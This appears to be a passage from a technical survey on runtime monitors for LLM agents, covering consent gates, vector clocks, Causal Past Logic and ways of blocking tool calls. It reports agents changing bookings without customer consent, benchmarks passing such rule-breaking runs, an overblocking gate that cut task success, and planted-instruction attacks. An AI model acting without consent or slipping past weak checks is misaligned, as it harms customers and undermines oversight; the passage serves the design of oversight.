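Concordat was bound to score zero, because its gate and the metric use the same test for "yes". The useful evidence is therefore how often the standard agent broke the rule. Sikaroudi read the customer's message preceding each of 49 flagged changes, and in 47 cases the customer had not agreed. The benchmark missed most of these violations. In the first round with Haiku, 8 of the 13 runs that broke the rule still got full marks because the booking ended up as expected.

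Neither difference in task success is statistically significant, but the Haiku data are still compatible with a loss of about 12 percentage points. In 11 of the 13 runs that only the standard agent passed, the Concordat agent transferred the customer to a human after repeated refusals. Sikaroudi then told the agent that pushback is neither a confirmation nor a reason for a transfer. With this instruction, the gpt-4.1 agent made fewer transfers than the standard agent, but the model had also changed, so the instruction may not be the reason.

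Checking for a keyword is also a poor test of consent, since "yes, but not that one" would pass. One "yes" also unlocks every tool that changes bookings until the customer's next message, so the agent can describe one change and make another. The release team had the same problem when version 9 got through on an approval of version 8. A better gate would allow only the exact change the customer confirmed.

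*llmcontract*, a related system documented on PyPI, is a Python monitor based on session types. If software can't classify a message as yes or no, the monitor returns "Unrecognized" and keeps its state so that the agent can ask again. Its developers replayed 1,755 recorded τ²-bench runs that had passed and found that 11 (0.6%) had changed the database without the required confirmation. Sikaroudi's much higher rates therefore probably reflect the pressure on the agents.

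*XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compiles a written protocol into a program that checks each agent's output before other agents can rely on it. When a value changes, the program can also invalidate the values that depend on it, so it could revoke an approval when the approved code changes. In telecom tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share of runs that followed the policy rose from 63.7% to 100%, with no loss of task success. With the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, it rose only from 77.2% to 82.5%.

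### Agents without a shared clock

Concordat's protocol covers one agent's session, but in a team of agents, the build agent's next step may depend on what the developer agent just did on another machine. Timestamps don't solve this, because clocks on different machines disagree and an agent can't act on a message that hasn't arrived.

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, replaced physical time with the relation "happened before", written →. It is the smallest relation that satisfies three rules:

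1. If *a* comes before *b* in the same process, then *a* → *b*.
2. If *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt, then *a* → *b*.
3. If *a* → *b* and *b* → *c*, then *a* → *c*.

If neither *a* → *b* nor *b* → *a* holds, the two events are concurrent, and neither can have influenced the other.

A vector clock, which is a list with one counter per agent, lets each agent track this relation. An agent adds one to its own counter at every event and attaches the list to every message it sends. When it receives a message, it sets each counter in its list to the larger of the current value and the value in the message, then adds one to its own counter. In the following run, the agents send a review request, an approval and a notice that the code has changed.

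| Event | Clock (developer, reviewer, build) |
|---|---|
| 1. The developer agent asks for a review of version 8 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2. The reviewer agent receives the request | (1, 1, 0) |
| 3. The reviewer agent sends its approval to the build agent | (1, 2, 0) |
| 4. The developer agent changes the code to version 9 and notifies the build agent | (2, 0, 0) |
| 5. The build agent receives the approval | (1, 2, 1) |
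| 6. The build agent decides to deploy | (1, 2, 2) |
| 7. The build agent receives the notice | (2, 2, 3) |

One event happened before another exactly when none of its counters is larger than the other's and at least one is smaller. Event 1 therefore happened before event 6, even though the developer agent had not yet sent the build agent anything. Event 4 has the larger first counter and event 6 has the larger second and third, so the two events are concurrent, and the build agent could not have known about the change when it decided.

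Lamport's own clocks give each event one number, which always increases along →. Event 4 would get 2 and event 6 would get 5. These numbers alone don't show whether the change came before the decision or was concurrent with it.

### Causal Past Logic

Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, uses vector clocks to write conditions about what an agent can know. The logic, first published in May 2026, extends ZipperGen, in which one agent owns each decision. It has these main expressions:

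- @*A*.*x* is the value of variable *x* at the latest event of agent *A* that the deciding agent can know about.
- @*A*(φ) means that the formula φ held at that event.
- Yφ means that φ held at the agent's previous event.
- φ S ψ, read "φ since ψ", means that ψ held at some point and φ has held at every event after it.

The build agent's condition for deploying could be

$$\begin{aligned}&@\text{Developer}.\mathit{version}=\mathit{version}\;\wedge\;@\text{Reviewer}.\mathit{version}=\mathit{version}\\ &\wedge\;@\text{Reviewer}\big((\mathit{status}\neq\text{rejected}\wedge\mathit{status}\neq\text{pending})\;\mathsf{S}\;\mathit{status}=\text{approved}\big),\end{aligned}$$

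where a plain "version" outside the last bracket is the one that the build agent wants to deploy. The formula requires that the latest known code and the latest known review both concern this version, and that no rejection or new review has followed the approval.

Each agent evaluates such formulas locally. For every agent it has heard about, it keeps a row with the truth values of all parts of the formula and any variables that others need. It works like this:

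1. When a message arrives, the agent compares the vector clocks. If the sender knows of later events for some agent, the receiver copies that agent's row.
2. It adds one to its own counter and updates its own variables.
3. It evaluates every part of the formula again. For "since" it needs only the previous result, because φ S ψ holds now if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and φ S ψ held at the previous event.
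4. It attaches its clock and rows to every message it sends.

At event 6 the build agent's condition is true because the approval included the developer agent's row from event 1, which still has version 8. The condition becomes false when the notice arrives at event 7. Suppose instead that the notice arrives before the approval. The approval still carries the older row for the developer agent, but that row's counter is 1 and the build agent already has 2, so the build agent keeps version 9 and the condition is false. A program that relied on the latest message to arrive could have deployed version 8.

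Bollig proved that the locally computed value always agrees with the formula's meaning at that event, and checked the proof in Lean. The proof concerns only the information available to the agent, so in the original order the build agent still deploys after the code has changed. No local formula can stop this while the notice is on its way. To prevent it, either the deploy tool has to compare versions itself or the developer agent has to agree not to change the code until the deployment is over.

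Negated conditions also need care. If the build agent has received no messages from the reviewer agent, a basic condition on the reviewer's variables counts as false. Requiring "the reviewer's status is approved" then blocks the deployment, as it should. But requiring "it is not the case that the reviewer's status is rejected" would let the deployment through without any review, because the negation of a false condition is true.

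The monitor adds little delay compared with a model call, which takes seconds. For a code-review condition with four agents, it took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event, excluding the time to encode and send messages. It also added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a test with 16 conditions, increasing the number of agents from two to 32 raised the added data from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes.

Bollig also asked OpenAI's Codex, running gpt-6-astra, to write workflows with such conditions from short descriptions. All six attempts, three for each of two tasks, ended with a correct workflow. In one, the model first placed "since" outside the @ operator, so that it referred to the wrong agent's history, but the model's own tests exposed the mistake. Neither task required matching a result to a version, which the release team needs most. The experiments don't measure how often these conditions stop real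 agents from making bad decisions.

### Withholding, rejecting and reporting

A monitor can withhold a forbidden tool, reject the call when it comes, or let it through and report it.

| Method | Cost | Delay | Risk of stalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | From 12% less to 11% more in the airline tests | None for the check, but the agent may have to ask again | The agent may give up or pass the task on |
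| Rejecting | At least one wasted model reply per refusal | The time for another reply | The agent may repeat the call or lose its way |
| Reporting | Only the check itself | None | None, but the damage is done |

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested rejection and reporting with the same rules on seven models. When the software blocked a forbidden call and explained why, five of the seven models followed the procedure better, and accuracy rose by about two percentage points on average, but runs got longer. When the software instead ended a run after three violations of the same rule, four models had their worst results because the agents had no chance to recover.

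A milder version let a blocked call through if the agent repeated it unchanged. Models rarely did so, but that version would still be unsafe for a deploy tool. Rules with "eventually" can't trigger a block, so the software checks them only at the end of the run.

Strict gates can also stop useful work, as TraceFix's mediator did. In Ray's experiment, an agent faced planted instructions, and the gate was a small language model that judged each of the agent's calls. The attacks succeeded in 45 of 949 runs without the gate and in 4 with it. But the gate blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a second comparison on 389 tasks, five attacks succeeded only when the gate was on. Some of this may be chance, but a blocked agent tries something else, so logs from runs without a gate aren't enough to fully predict what will happen with one.

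A refusal can start an endless loop if the program around the agent keeps asking for another attempt. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a scan of 6,549 agent projects that flagged 74 possible endless loops. Unlimited retries, tool calls and conversations accounted for 47 findings. Every refusal therefore needs a limit on further attempts and a defined next step, such as asking a person.

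Withholding has not been tested in the same way. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that studies rarely keep the protocol's state fixed while varying how strongly it restricts the agent. For a single agent, withholding seems the better default because the model wastes no replies on forbidden calls. In Sikaroudi's first round with pressure, Haiku attempted only one forbidden call.

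In a team of agents, withholding disallowed tools isn't enough, because the team's state can change after a tool is offered, while the model is still replying. The monitor has to check the state again when the call arrives and reject the call if it is no longer allowed.
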